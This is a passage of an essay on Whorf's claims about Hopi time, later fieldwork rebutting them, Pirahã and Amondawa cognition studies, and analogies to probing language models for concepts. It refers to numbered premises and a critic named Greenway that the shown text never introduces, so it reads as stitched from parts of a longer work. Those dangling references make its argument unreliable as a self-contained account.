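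Whorf was also inconsistent about how firmly he held this conclusion. He twice said that it would be "gratuitous" to assume that Hopi speakers share our notion of time, which only warns against taking this for granted. But he also stated outright that they don't have it, a claim that needs much more evidence.

According to Whorf, Hopi speakers can describe everything observable without this notion, just as non-Euclidean geometries can describe space without Euclid's axioms. He thought their language divided the world into what is already manifest, which covers the past and most of the present, and what is still becoming manifest, which covers the future together with thoughts, wishes and hopes. He put what we call time, as a relation between past events, in the first category. On his account, two past events are a long time apart if many periodic motions took place between them. So even in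 his most extreme essay, Whorf did not deny that Hopi speakers can order past events and compare the intervals between them.

### His grammatical evidence

Whorf set out most of his evidence in *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, a paper he wrote in 1939. It compares Hopi with English, French, German and other European languages, which he treated as a single group.

English speakers count days the same way they count men, although ten days can't be present together as ten men can. Whorf reported that Hopi speakers use plurals and cardinal numbers (one, two, three) only for things that can form a group. For days they use ordinals (first, second, third) with a singular noun. Instead of "they stayed ten days", they say "they stayed until the eleventh day", and instead of saying that ten days is more than nine, they say that the tenth day is later than the ninth. Whorf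 compared this to counting repeated visits by the same man. He thought that the English pattern leads its speakers to picture time as a length made of separate units, like a row of bottles.

Words such as "morning" and "summer" are nouns in English, but according to Whorf, their Hopi equivalents belong to a special class of adverbs and mean something like "while it is morning". Hopi speakers never use them as subjects or objects, so they can't say that summer is hot, only that it is hot when it is summer. English speakers can talk about "a year of time" on the model of "a bottle of milk", as if the year were a container and time the substance inside it. Whorf thought that Hopi speakers had no basis in their language for inventing such a substance.

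Whorf also argued that Hopi verbs have no tenses like ours, and that their endings show whether the speaker is reporting something that has happened or is happening, expecting something, or stating a general truth. For example, *momoyam piktota* can mean that the women are making piki, a kind of bread, or that they were making it. With the ending *-ni*, *momoyam piktotani* means that they will be making it. If *-ni* is a future tense, it places the event after the moment of speaking. Whorf said that it marks the event as expected. Speakers can also use *-ni* for past intentions, which favors his view. *Nu' saytini* means "I will smile", but *nu' as saytini* can mean "I was going to smile".

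Finally, Whorf reported that Hopi speakers hardly ever describe time in spatial terms, whereas English speakers do so when they call a meeting long or short. He admitted a few traces of spatial language, such as a word for "long in duration" that seems to share a root with "large".

This paper makes the essay's sweeping claim about the language hard to accept, even if all the essay's examples are right. Whorf wrote that Hopi has verb forms showing whether one event happens before, after, or at the same time as another. He also described a large class of words, which he called tensors, for intensity, tendency, duration and sequence, and said Hopi has abundant means of expressing duration "directly as such". Yet in the essay he had denied that any Hopi expression refers directly to enduring or lasting. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant something special by "enduring".

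The paper also attributes a sense of time to Hopi speakers. Whorf thought the essence of time is a subjective experience of "becoming later and later". He argued that European languages cover this experience with an imaginary line of units and that Hopi does not.

### How he gathered it

Whorf got most of his information from one speaker, Ernest Naquayouma, who came from the village of Toreva on Second Mesa and was living in New York City. Hannah McElgunn's study of their collaboration, summarized in History of Anthropology Review's *Afterlives of Whorf*, follows their contact from 1932 to 1939. The two men began working together almost immediately after Naquayouma visited a phonology class at Yale. In 1938, Whorf also made a short trip to Mishongnovi, another village on Second Mesa.

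Linguists of the time often described a language from the speech of one person. One clear example is enough to show that a form exists, but this method is much less reliable for showing that a form does not exist, since the speaker may not use it or the linguist may never ask a question that brings it up. Whorf's several years of work should have revealed the common forms, but he could easily have missed rarer ones.

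Whorf had noticed some of what he later called absent. In a text from 1936, reproduced in New Learning Online's *Whorf on the Hopi Language*, he wrote that Hopi "has three tenses": present-past, future, and a generalized tense for what usually happens. By 1938 he was calling the same three forms "assertions". He therefore denied that Hopi has tenses because he had decided that these forms did not refer to time, not because he had searched for tenses and found none.

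### What Gipper and Malotki found

The German linguist Helmut Gipper visited the Hopi reservation to check Whorf's claims and published a book about them in 1972. *Is There a Linguistic Relativity Principle?* (Gipper, 1979) condensed the results into ten corrections. He reported that some Hopi words for periods of time are nouns, that some of these have plurals, and that speakers use them as subjects.

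One of his informants, Mr. Kootshongsi, told him that Hopi speakers can count months just as they count objects. "Two months" is *löyöm múyawt*, which uses a special form for pairs, and "three months" is *payom múmúyawt*, which forms the plural by repeating the start of the noun. These examples contradict what Whorf had said about counting.

The evidence on whether the Hopi count days was less clear. Some informants combined a cardinal number with a singular noun, as in "five day". Gipper pointed out that English speakers also say "five foot" and German speakers say *fünf Pfund* ("five pound"), and nobody concludes that they aren't counting. But he also found expressions that literally mean "four-times-day", and he answered "yes and no" to whether Whorf was entitled to say that the Hopi don't really count days. He called Whorf's claim questionable and thought it depended on interpretation.

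Malotki was Gipper's student and learned Hopi well. Gipper wrote in the late 1970s that Malotki had spent three years in the field, and later accounts give four years of research on Third Mesa. Malotki's book opens with a Hopi sentence about someone waking a girl again early the next morning, at the hour when people pray to the sun, and gives hundreds more Hopi sentences, mostly from natural speech. The linguist Bernard Comrie called the result "devastating" in a review quoted on Northern Arizona University's *Hopi Time* page, and remarked that Whorf had presented his ideas without a single Hopi sentence or phrase.

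Malotki's evidence includes practices as well as words. Casad (1985), in a review titled *Hopi Time*, lists the main kinds. The Hopi used the day, the month and the seasons as calendar units. They distinguished stages of light before dawn and after sunset, and they timed their crop work by where on the horizon the sun rose and set. They also kept track of time with knotted strings, notched sticks, and holes in a wall that lined up with the sun's rays at certain times of year.

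Malotki argued that Hopi speakers do describe time in terms of space. For example, *ep* can mean either "there" or "then". Endings that mark location on words for places also appear on words for noon, evening and summer, although Whorf had said that such words contain nothing like the "in" of "in the house". Malotki also concluded that the verb ending *-ni* marks future tense and that its other uses, such as commands and wishes, are secondary. If so, Hopi distinguishes future from non-future, whereas English is usually said to distinguish past from non-past.

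Not all of these results contradict Whorf equally:

| Whorf on Hopi | Gipper or Malotki | How far they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers don't count periods of time as they count objects | "Three months" has a cardinal number and a plural noun; "five day" has a singular one | Directly for months, less clearly for days |
| Words for times of day and seasons are adverbs, never subjects | Some words for periods of time are nouns and can be subjects | Directly, if Whorf meant all such words |
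| Speakers hardly use spatial words for time | *Ep* means "there" and "then", and "noon" and "summer" take endings for place | Directly, unless these forms have one general meaning that covers both |
| *-ni* marks expectation | *-ni* marks the future | They agree on the form and on most of its uses |
| No noun corresponds to "time" | Gipper suspected that one had existed, but his informants denied it | Hardly at all |

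More examples may not settle whether *-ni* marks tense. Comrie praised Malotki's book but questioned its tense analysis, because so many uses of *-ni* have more to do with possibility or intention than with time. If he is right, Hopi has no tenses, as Whorf said. The 1998 Hopi dictionary follows Malotki's analysis, but it is not an independent check, since Northern Arizona University lists him as one of the dictionary's four editors.

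Malotki's case as a whole convinced Casad, but he thought Malotki sometimes exaggerated his differences with Whorf. For example, Malotki analyzed *tapki*, "it got to be early evening", as a verb built from "light" and "go in", so he had to assume a silent suffix to explain why it can take noun endings. Casad found it simpler to say the word is both noun-like and verb-like. Either way, some Hopi words for times of day behave quite differently from the English noun "evening", which was part of Whorf's point.

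### The defense of Whorf

Whorf's defenders argue that Malotki refuted a claim Whorf hadn't made. The anthropologist John Lucy points out that when Whorf says what Hopi lacks, he puts "time" in quotation marks and writes "what we call". Lucy takes Whorf to mean that the Hopi conceive of time differently from English speakers, partly because of their grammar, so a list of Hopi time words doesn't refute him.

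The quotation marks are weak evidence. In the crucial sentences, the 1950 printing of the essay has none around "time" but the 1956 edition does, so an editor may have added them or a printer may have dropped them. However, both versions include the phrase "what we call time" and the description of a smoothly flowing continuum. Whorf's 1939 paper also supports Lucy, because in it he says Hopi speakers experience things becoming later.

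In 1991 Penny Lee defended a more specific part of Whorf's work, his account of tensors. She compared it with Malotki's and argued that Whorf had noticed features of these words that are lost if we simply call them adverbs of time. If she is right, a word can be relevant to time without being a time word in the English sense, and translating it as an English time word hides the difference.

Leanne Hinton made a related objection in her review of Malotki's book. He sometimes translated an expression that means "three repetitions" as "three times", and the English word "times" makes the Hopi expression look temporal. She thought that he treated any Hopi sentence as temporal if its English translation was, and never gave a criterion for deciding which concepts are about time. This is a fair objection to some of his examples, but it hardly applies to a calendar string with one knot for each day.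 (The university's page on the book quotes praise from both Hinton and Comrie, but neither of these objections.)

Dinwoodie (2006), in *Time and the Individual in Native North America*, questioned Malotki's methods and argued that he had not shown that the Hopi have a concept of time "as we know it". Dinwoodie quotes Hopi speakers who contrast a traditional experience of time, tied to ceremonies and natural cycles, with the time of clocks and schools. Unlike word lists, this testimony bears directly on what people think. But people who can explain the contrast evidently understand both kinds of time, and the difference they describe might come from ceremonies and schools rather than from grammar.

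The two sides hardly disagree that there is some difference between how Hopi and English speakers conceive of time. John Leavitt, in a 2011 history of linguistic relativity, notes that Malotki himself accepted this, and Casad reports the same from the end of Malotki's book. Gipper had reached the same conclusion, and described the Hopi conception as cyclic, like a wheel that turns on one spot without moving forward.

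Gipper's evidence for the difference is mostly anecdotal. When he asked what time the snake dances would start, people told him that the time had to be ripe. In one house he saw a stopped alarm clock and took it as a sign that clocks played no real part in Hopi life. But the family had used it to get the children ready for the school bus, so they could live by the clock when they had a reason to. Gipper also thought that European peasants have a similar cyclic sense of time. If so, the Hopi conception probably owes more to farming than to grammar, because those peasants speak the languages Whorf contrasted with Hopi.

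### Two steps in Whorf's inference

Whorf found no Hopi form that refers to time and inferred first that the language has none, and then that its speakers have no notion of time as a smooth flow. Each inference needs its own support, as do the inferences from a failed probe to a missing concept.

#### From "I found none" to "there are none"

Malotki's data undermine this step. If "time" has its ordinary meaning, the conclusion that Hopi contains no reference to time is false, because the language has many words for it. Malotki thought Whorf simply had too little data. That is a good explanation for why Whorf missed the plural of "month", which a larger sample of speakers could reveal.

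A small sample is a poor explanation for *-ni*, since Whorf knew the form and described when people use it. The same may be true of counting days, where Gipper thought the facts allowed more than one interpretation. In these cases, Whorf's "none" depended on what he counted as a reference to time, so a larger sample would not have changed his answer.

Narrowing the meaning of "time" can therefore protect Whorf's claim about the language, but it can also make the claim less informative. Manfredi (1995), in *Can Whorfianism be modernized?*, argues that we can't test the claim until we know what "reference to time" means. Whorf's other remarks suggest that he meant time conceived as an object, a region or a quantity. Manfredi thinks this reading makes the claim trivial, because Hopi would of course have no exact equivalent of "time" as a New England intellectual of the mid-twentieth century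 understood it, and any speaker could fill the gap by borrowing or inventing a word.

A more interesting reading, between these two, is that Hopi grammar as a whole never treats periods of time as countable things. This isn't trivial, because it predicts that nobody will find plural months, nouns for periods of time used as subjects, or spatial endings on words for seasons. Gipper and Malotki found all three. Lucy's defense answers the charge that Whorf denied the Hopi any concept of time, but it can't save these predictions, which Whorf made about specific forms.

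A defender of Whorf could reply that the language had changed. Gipper and Malotki worked more than thirty years after Whorf, partly in other villages, and English had largely replaced the higher Hopi numbers. Whorf suspected English influence when he found a locative ending on the word for "year". But Casad says that Malotki carefully identified English patterns in his examples, and English has no special form for pairs, so the Hopi phrase for "two months" can't be a word-for-word copy. English might still have encouraged people to count months this way. The knotted strings and the observation of sunrise points are harder to explain as borrowings from English.

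#### From "no form" to "no notion"

Malotki's data show that the premise of this step is false, at least in the ordinary sense of "time", but they can't show whether the conclusion would follow if the premise were true. The conclusion could still be true, because a language can have many words for days, seasons and "yesterday" without its speakers thinking of time as a continuum that flows everywhere at the same rate. A knotted string shows that someone counts days, which is enough to refute Greenway, but it doesn't show what the person takes a day to be.

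Whorf supported the step by arguing that Hopi speakers can describe everything they observe without the notion of flowing time, and that we therefore have no reason to attribute it to them. But people may well have a notion they could do without. Whorf himself said that the theory of relativity also describes the universe without flowing time, and he didn't conclude that physicists lack the everyday notion.

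Whorf also cited Hopi culture as evidence. Hopi communities announce events well in advance and rehearse, pray and prepare for them at length. Whorf connected this with counting days as repeated visits by the same man. You can influence a man's next visit by how you treat him today, but you can't change one man by working on another. However, Whorf looked for cultural parallels after he had analyzed the grammar, and people who think of time as a line have just as much reason to prepare for the future, so the preparations provide little evidence for his hypothesis.

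One of Gipper's observations gives a reason to doubt inferences from language to thought in general. Speakers on the reservation usually count days by adding an ending, *-tok*, that originally meant "night", but none of his informants knew this. A linguist who analyzed the word without asking them might have concluded that the Hopi think of a period of days as a row of nights. The same objection applies to Whorf's claim that English speakers picture ten days as a row of bottles, which he inferred from English grammar without testing any English speakers.

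Whorf's contrast depends on his claim about English as much as on his claim about Hopi. Manfredi argues that Whorf's real mistake was to assume that English tenses treat past and future symmetrically, as Newton's physics does. In Manfredi's view, languages generally treat the future differently because the future, unlike the past, branches into possibilities. If that is right, English grammar is closer to Whorf's description of Hopi than he thought, and some English speakers may have learned the idea of time as a smooth continuum from physics and philosophy.

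Finding out whether Hopi speakers had such a notion would have required tasks that tested their reasoning about time without depending on the disputed grammatical forms. Psychologists later ran such experiments with speakers of other languages, but neither Whorf nor Malotki ran them with the Hopi. Whorf reasonably warned against assuming that the Hopi share our notion of time, but assuming that they don't would be just as unwarranted.

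## What missing words show about missing concepts, and how far this carries over to models

Linguistic determinism is the claim that the language people speak determines which concepts they can have. Linguistic relativity is the weaker claim that language influences how people usually think, without limiting which concepts they can have. If determinism were true, Whorf could have safely inferred from a missing form in Hopi that its speakers lacked the corresponding concept. To test determinism, researchers need tasks in which people can show they have a concept without using words for it.

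### Matching spools without counting

The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers who live along the Maici River in the Brazilian Amazon, have three words for quantity, *hói*, *hoí* and *baágiso*, which researchers used to translate as "one", "two" and "many". In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) tested seven speakers and got most of his data from four men. In his simplest task, he laid out a row of batteries and asked the participant to match it. Participants did well with up to three batteries and got about 75 percent of the longer rows right. In some harder versions, accuracy fell to zero for the largest numbers.

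On average, participants put down the right number, but for targets above three, the standard deviation of their responses was about 15 percent of the target. College students make errors of about this size when they estimate a quantity without counting. For a row of eight, the standard deviation would be 1.2, so if the errors are roughly normal, someone estimating would put down exactly eight only about a third of the time. Gordon concluded that the Pirahã could not represent exact quantities even as small as four or five, and called this a "rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism".

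*Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) tested what the three words mean. The researchers showed six speakers one spool of thread, then two, and so on up to ten, and asked each time how many there were. All six called a single spool *hói*. With four speakers, the researchers also started at ten spools and removed one at a time, and these speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word apparently means something like "few", and Pirahã seems to have no word for any exact number, not even one. The researchers would have missed this if they had only counted upward.

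Before this test of the words, they had given 14 adults five matching tasks. In each task, the researchers put out spools, and the participant had to put the same number of balloons in a line. In the first three tasks, the spools were in a parallel row, a row with uneven gaps, or a row pointing away from the participant. In the last two, the researchers hid the row behind a folder or dropped the spools one at a time into an opaque cup. Caleb Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, reports that he and the linguist Keren Madora repeated three of these tasks with 14 speakers from another village.

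| Task | Correct, Frank and colleagues | Correct, Everett and Madora |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel row | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| Uneven gaps | 50 of 56 | not repeated |
| Row pointing away | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Hidden row | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Spools in a cup | 12 of 36 | not repeated |

The Pirahã scored nearly perfectly on parallel rows, and Frank and colleagues conclude that they understand that one object too many or too few makes a match wrong. On this account, number words don't create the concept of exact quantity. They help people keep track of an exact number across time or space, which the harder tasks require. MIT's *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, a page from the laboratory that ran the study, adds that English speakers behave somewhat like the Pirahã when another task occupies their verbal resources.

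#### Why the second village did worse

Everett suggests that the villagers whom Frank and colleagues tested had an advantage. Madora had lived in their village and tried to teach people to count with number words she invented. The MIT page says in reply that none of the participants knew any count words or could do the tasks that need counting. The table supports this reply, since useful number words should have helped most with the harder tasks, and the two villages had identical scores on those. But Madora's lessons also included exercises in recognizing quantities, which may have taught the villagers what a matching task requires without teaching them to count.

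If so, the lower score in the other village doesn't show that anyone there lacked a concept. The MIT page argues that people who fail may have thought an approximate match was good enough, so only successes are easy to interpret. Everett thinks misunderstanding is very unlikely, because the researchers had a fluent translator and the errors showed the steady 15 percent spread of careful estimation. The spread does rule out random answers, but people who can't match exactly and people who don't realize they have to would both estimate, and their errors would look the same.

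In another test, Everett stomped on the ground several times while striking it with a log, and asked ten Pirahã speakers to repeat what he had done. When he stomped twice, they stomped 3.75 times on average. Pirahã speakers are accurate with two objects in the basic matching tasks, so this result probably has more to do with the task than with their grasp of number.

Even the successes are limited evidence that participants represent exact number, because a participant can match a parallel row by putting one balloon next to each spool, without representing how many there are altogether. Frank and colleagues make this point themselves, and do not claim that the Pirahã represent the exact size of large sets. *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) describes a similar division between exact and approximate number. Speakers of Mundurukú, which has no words for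 numbers beyond five, could compare and add large quantities approximately but failed at exact arithmetic above four or five.

#### Whether the words are really missing

Claims about missing words are negative results too, and some have turned out to be false. Everett mentions Jarawara, another Amazonian language, which one linguist described as having no native number words. Later work found that it had them.

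The evidence is better for Pirahã. Frank and colleagues point out that researchers had worked with the Pirahã for more than 50 years without reporting any other number words, and that speakers never used a word for "exactly one" on the nine separate occasions when they looked at a single spool. If speakers used such a word 28 percent of the time or more, the chance of never hearing it in nine independent trials would be about 5 percent or less. Nine trials alone can't rule out a rarer word. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this but think such a word is unlikely.

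### Time without a word for time

Amondawa is a language of the Brazilian Amazon with no word for time in general, none for "month" or "year", and numbers only up to four. In *When Time is not Space*, Sinha, Da Silva Sinha and colleagues (2011) used observation and structured language tasks to study how its speakers talk about time. They found that speakers don't use the language's many expressions for location and movement to talk about time, the way English speakers do when they say that summer is coming. The Amondawa divide the year into a dry and a rainy season, and people take new names as they enter new stages of life.

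Chris Sinha told the BBC in 2011 that Amondawa speakers can talk about events and their order, so the team was not describing a people without time. The team had not found a notion of time as something separate from the events that happen in it. He also said that Amondawa speakers who learn Portuguese have no trouble with its spatial expressions for time. This is hard to reconcile with linguistic determinism, since these speakers could evidently understand the expressions despite speaking Amondawa.

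The Amondawa study is weaker evidence about thought than the Pirahã studies because its main findings concern how people talk. It had no clear counterpart to the parallel row of spools, a task people could pass without the missing expressions. *Event-based time in three indigenous Amazonian and Xinguan cultures and languages* extends the findings to three more languages and reports no evidence of a conceptual timeline in any of them. It also says that, although these languages have no dedicated words for past or future, their speakers can conceive of both in terms of perception and cognition. Researchers have found no sign that speakers of Awetý, one of the three, count periods of time with numerals, but have documented the use of a knotted string to estimate how long a planned fishing trip would take. Such a string would be a reasonable basis for a nonverbal test of how people reason about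 duration.

### Up and down, east and west

Two other studies tested whether speakers of different languages arrange time differently in space. English speakers mostly describe time with words for front and back, as in "the weeks ahead". Mandarin speakers do this too, but they also call last month the "upper" month and next month the "lower" one.

In *Does Language Shape Thought?*, Boroditsky (2001) tested whether speaking Mandarin leads people to think of time vertically. Mandarin and English speakers first answered questions about pictures of objects arranged either side by side or one above the other. They then judged whether English statements such as "March comes earlier than April" were true. The English speakers were faster after the horizontal pictures, and the Mandarin speakers were faster after the vertical ones.

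*Re-evaluating Evidence for Linguistic Relativity* (January and Kako, 2007) reported six failed attempts to replicate Boroditsky's effect in English speakers. *Do Chinese and English Speakers Think about Time Differently?* (Chen, 2007) reported four failed attempts to replicate her experiments. Chen also estimated that Chinese speakers use horizontal expressions for time more often than vertical ones, which casts doubt on the basis for her prediction.

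The ten failures are strong evidence that this priming effect is absent or very small, but much weaker evidence that the two groups think about time in the same way, because all ten used similar priming tasks. In 2011, Boroditsky, Fuhrman and McCormick instead showed participants two photographs of the same person and had them press a key to show whether the second came from earlier or later in that person's life. When the keys were one above the other, Mandarin speakers were faster if the upper key meant "earlier", and English speakers showed no such difference. This result supports relativity at most, since it doesn't show that English speakers are unable to understand a vertical timeline. Its cause might be the tradition of writing Chinese from top to bottom rather than the spoken language.

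Boroditsky and Gaby (2010), in *Remembrances of Times East*, worked in Pormpuraaw, an Aboriginal community in northern Australia. Speakers of Kuuk Thaayorre, one of its languages, generally use compass directions where English speakers would say "left" and "right". Participants received shuffled sets of pictures, such as a man at different ages, and put each set in order on the ground. They did this while facing in different directions, and nobody told them which way they were facing. Americans arranged the pictures from left to right whichever way they faced. The Pormpuraaw participants tended to arrange them from east to west:

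| Facing | Order from the participant's point of view | Left to right? | East to west? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | Left to right | Yes | Yes |
| North | Right to left | No | Yes |
| East | Toward the body | No | Yes |
| West | Away from the body | No | Yes |

If participants followed the pattern perfectly and faced each direction equally often, a researcher who scored only for left-to-right order would count a quarter of the arrangements as correct. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that these people had no settled way of ordering events. Someone who scored by compass direction could make the same mistake about Americans, whose arrangements would look inconsistent when they turned around.

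### Where the comparison with probing holds

The comparison between missing words and failed probes is only an analogy. dnhkng's blog post *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* applies ideas associated with Whorf to language models, but it is about whether models organize sentences by language or by meaning, not about what to infer from a failed probe.

The analogy works well for the choice of categories. Let e be +1 if a row of pictures runs from east to west and −1 if it runs from west to east. Let f be +1 if the person faces south and −1 if the person faces north. Then e × f is +1 when the row runs from the person's left to right and −1 when it runs from right to left. Disc color in Othello-GPT was a product of the same form, which is why linear probes did well only with the labels "mine" and "yours". In both cases, there was a reason to try the new categories besides the failure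 of the old ones. Kuuk Thaayorre speakers use compass directions in everyday speech, so Boroditsky and Gaby could predict the east-to-west order before the experiment.

Manfredi argues that the absence of a category from one language is "not decisive for conceptual semantics", and gives examples of languages that express time without a simple past tense. In Igbo, a West African language, the same kind of verb ending refers to the past with a verb for an event, as in "Dog went to Antelope's house", but can refer to the present with a verb for a state, as in "That place is full of seers". A linguist who looked only for an ending that always marks the past would not count this one, yet Igbo speakers can tell past from present. A linear probe can similarly miss a property that depends on a nonlinear combination of activations.

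Behavior can provide independent evidence about both people and models. The task with rows of balloons showed that the Pirahã grasped exact matching, which no study of their vocabulary could have found. If a model reliably orders pairs of events that its training text never compared, that is a reason to doubt that a failed search for dates means the model doesn't represent them. But the Pirahã could match a row without representing its total, and a model might order many events without representing their years, for example by using the fact that steam engines came before jet aircraft.

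### Where it breaks down

A missing word is more like something a model never writes than like a failed probe, because people produce words, while probes are applied to a model's internal activations. Linguists who infer a missing concept from a missing word have to reason from language to thought without observing what happens in between.

Researchers who have a model's weights can read and alter all its activations. They can run the same text through the same model as often as they like, and plant signals to measure how reliably a search finds them. Nobody can retest the Pirahã villagers as they were before Madora's lessons. A probe also gives the model no instructions to misunderstand, which largely removes one of the main explanations for failure in the Pirahã studies. A negative result about a model can therefore have much better support than Whorf's negative claims about Hopi. But full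 access doesn't help a researcher who is looking for the wrong thing, as the first linear probes on Othello-GPT showed.

Another difference is that most language models learn from text that already contains the investigator's vocabulary for time. English-language training text is full of years, dates and tenses, and a model has to predict them. This makes categories such as "year" a better choice for probing the model than English grammar was for studying Hopi. (Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves, which contain no words for colors, so there was less reason to expect it to use the researchers' labels.)

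The shared vocabulary also makes a model's behavior weaker evidence that it represents a concept. Pirahã speakers couldn't have learned to match rows by repeating sentences about exact numbers, because their language has no such sentences. But when a model writes that the Suez crisis came before the first Moon landing, it may have learned this from sentences that give their dates or order. To rule this out, a researcher has to ask questions whose answers are unlikely to be in the training text, which is difficult when few people know exactly what that text was.

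The prior probabilities differ even more. People in every society plan, remember and wait, so the probability that a group of people can tell earlier from later is close to 1 before anyone studies their language. If that probability is 0.999, a failed search with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 leaves it above 0.995. There is no agreed prior for a model. The same failure would lower a prior of 0.9 to 0.67, and a prior of 0.2 to 0.05. We can't reject the claim that a model has no concept of time just because the same claim about the Hopi was absurd, since much of that absurdity came from what we already knew about people.

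The prior is this high only for basic abilities. It is far from obvious that everyone has the notion of smoothly flowing time that Whorf said Hopi speakers lacked. For concepts like this, a failed search with enough power could reasonably change our minds about people as well as models.

### Concepts shared across languages in models

Research suggests that multilingual models share many concept representations across languages, rather than having a separate one for each language. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar activations in a model's middle layers. They could partly interpret these activations as words in the language that dominated the training text, usually English. When they used English words to alter the shared activations, the model's output in other languages changed predictably.

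In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two models to study grammatical concepts, including tense. They found features that many languages shared. When they removed only these features, the accuracy of classifiers for the grammatical concepts fell to nearly chance across languages. So at least some of what these models encode about tense isn't specific to one language.

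dnhkng's experiment uses four more recent models and is simpler. It compares the activations for 64 sentences, one on each of eight topics in each of eight languages. For the middle layers of all four models, the post reports that sentences on the same topic in different languages were more similar than sentences on different topics in the same language. Photosynthesis in Hindi was closer to photosynthesis in Japanese than to cooking in Hindi. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the average similarities were:

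| Pairs of sentences | Number of pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different languages | 224 | 0.902 |
| Different content, same language | 224 | 0.891 |
| Different content, different languages | 1,568 | 0.829 |

The difference between the first two rows is small, and the figures are a little puzzling. The post describes them as similarities after centering. If this means subtracting the average of the 64 sentences at each layer, they should average close to zero, but the average over all the pairs in the table is 0.84. They may come from uncentered activations or another kind of centering. The topics also differ so much that the test can't show whether tense or other grammatical features affect how a model processes a sentence, and dnhkng acknowledges that this is still an open question.

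dnhkng nevertheless concludes that the strong form of the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, which is linguistic determinism, does not survive. This goes too far even for models. Determinism is about what someone with only one language can think, and these models learned from many languages at once. A Hindi sentence might have activations like those of its Japanese translation because the model learned the concept from English text. A better test would train separate models on single languages, one with obligatory tense and one without, and compare how well each can order events when the task doesn't depend on tense.

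A researcher could train a year probe on English text and test it on Chinese text. Success would be good evidence that the two languages share a representation of the year, but the result may depend on the layer. In dnhkng's account of Qwen3.5-27B, the activations depend heavily on the language in roughly the first five of the model's 64 layers and again in the last twenty. A probe that failed to transfer from English to Chinese in those layers might still succeed in the middle ones.

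## What representing requires beyond encoding

Even if a probe for the year worked on both English and Chinese text, it would not show that the model represents the year, because a system can carry information without representing it. A tree in a temperate climate grows about one ring a year, so its rings carry very good information about its age. A forester can learn the age by counting the rings, but nothing in the tree counts them.

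Premise 4 was that if the model represented the concept, its activations would encode it, and premise 5 was that if the model had the concept, it would represent it. Both premises depend on what representing requires beyond carrying information. The philosopher Nicholas Shea writes that there is no strong consensus on this. He describes a family of theories in which representations are internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world, interact in internal processes, and do so in the service of some task. Tree rings stand in an exploitable relation to the world, but they don't interact in internal processes that serve a task.

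### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for language models. She suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
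- **Misrepresentation.** The activations for a given input could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

The "pattern" is the whole set of activations that the task's inputs produce at one place in the model. A single list of activations carries information only relative to some way of reading it.

In her main example, BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT has a state that stands for the word's part of speech and can be wrong.

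A successful probe is the evidence that activations carry information about a property. Harding starts from mutual information, but in her working definition, activations carry this information exactly when we can find a probe that predicts the property with low enough error. This describes decodability rather than encoding, and it makes premise 3 true by definition. It doesn't support premise 2, because a successful probe may exist that nobody has found.

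Evidence that a model uses the information it encodes comes from interventions. Researchers reduce the information about one property, leave the rest alone as far as they can, and check whether the output gets worse as they expected. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If it gives each 50 percent after the intervention, it was probably using information about whether the subject is singular. If it switches to 99 percent for "was" and 1 percent for "were", the intervention changed something else, because the verb still agrees with "man".

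Researchers test for misrepresentation by taking an input the model gets wrong and changing the activations to indicate the correct value. If BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence once its activations indicate that "waltzes" is a noun, then misrepresenting the word's part of speech helped cause the error.

Harding stresses that misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it. If a tree grows two rings in a year with unusual weather, its ring count no longer matches its age. But the count doesn't misrepresent the tree's age, because the tree never used it as a measure of age.

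A probe can easily confuse the two. Suppose a model gets the dates of most obscure battles wrong, and its activations contain the year it would answer but nothing else about the date. If its errors are independent of the true years, a linear probe trained on the true years can reach at most

R² = 1 / (1 + k)

where k is the variance of the model's errors divided by the variance of the true years. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true years, k is 9 and the best possible R² is 0.1. Yet a probe trained to predict the model's own answers could score 1. A researcher who tried only the true years might conclude that the model doesn't represent dates, when in fact it represents them wrongly.

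### Yetman's alternative

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the criterion of misrepresentation. He proposes that an internal state of a system represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, which means behavior that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt.
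- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behavior.

He illustrates these with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the kind of ink available where it was printed. Someone navigating with the map bases their turns on the streets it shows, but doesn't use the information about the ink. The map therefore represents the streets but not the ink.

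Harding included misrepresentation because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman objects that a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with a mostly inaccurate one. A driver who aligns an accurate map with south instead of north will reliably get lost. Another driver, whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, will do fine by staying on the highways.

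These examples show that a wrong representation doesn't always cause failure, but they don't show that something can be a representation without being able to be wrong. Yetman describes the second map as partly incorrect, so it meets Harding's criterion. Harding also allows for such cases, writing that misrepresentation typically, though not always, worsens performance. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether researchers need to test for misrepresentation separately.

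Harding and Yetman's disagreement about tasks matters more for negative results. Harding holds that activations represent a property relative to a particular task. Yetman thinks this makes representations explain too little, because a map helps someone get from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

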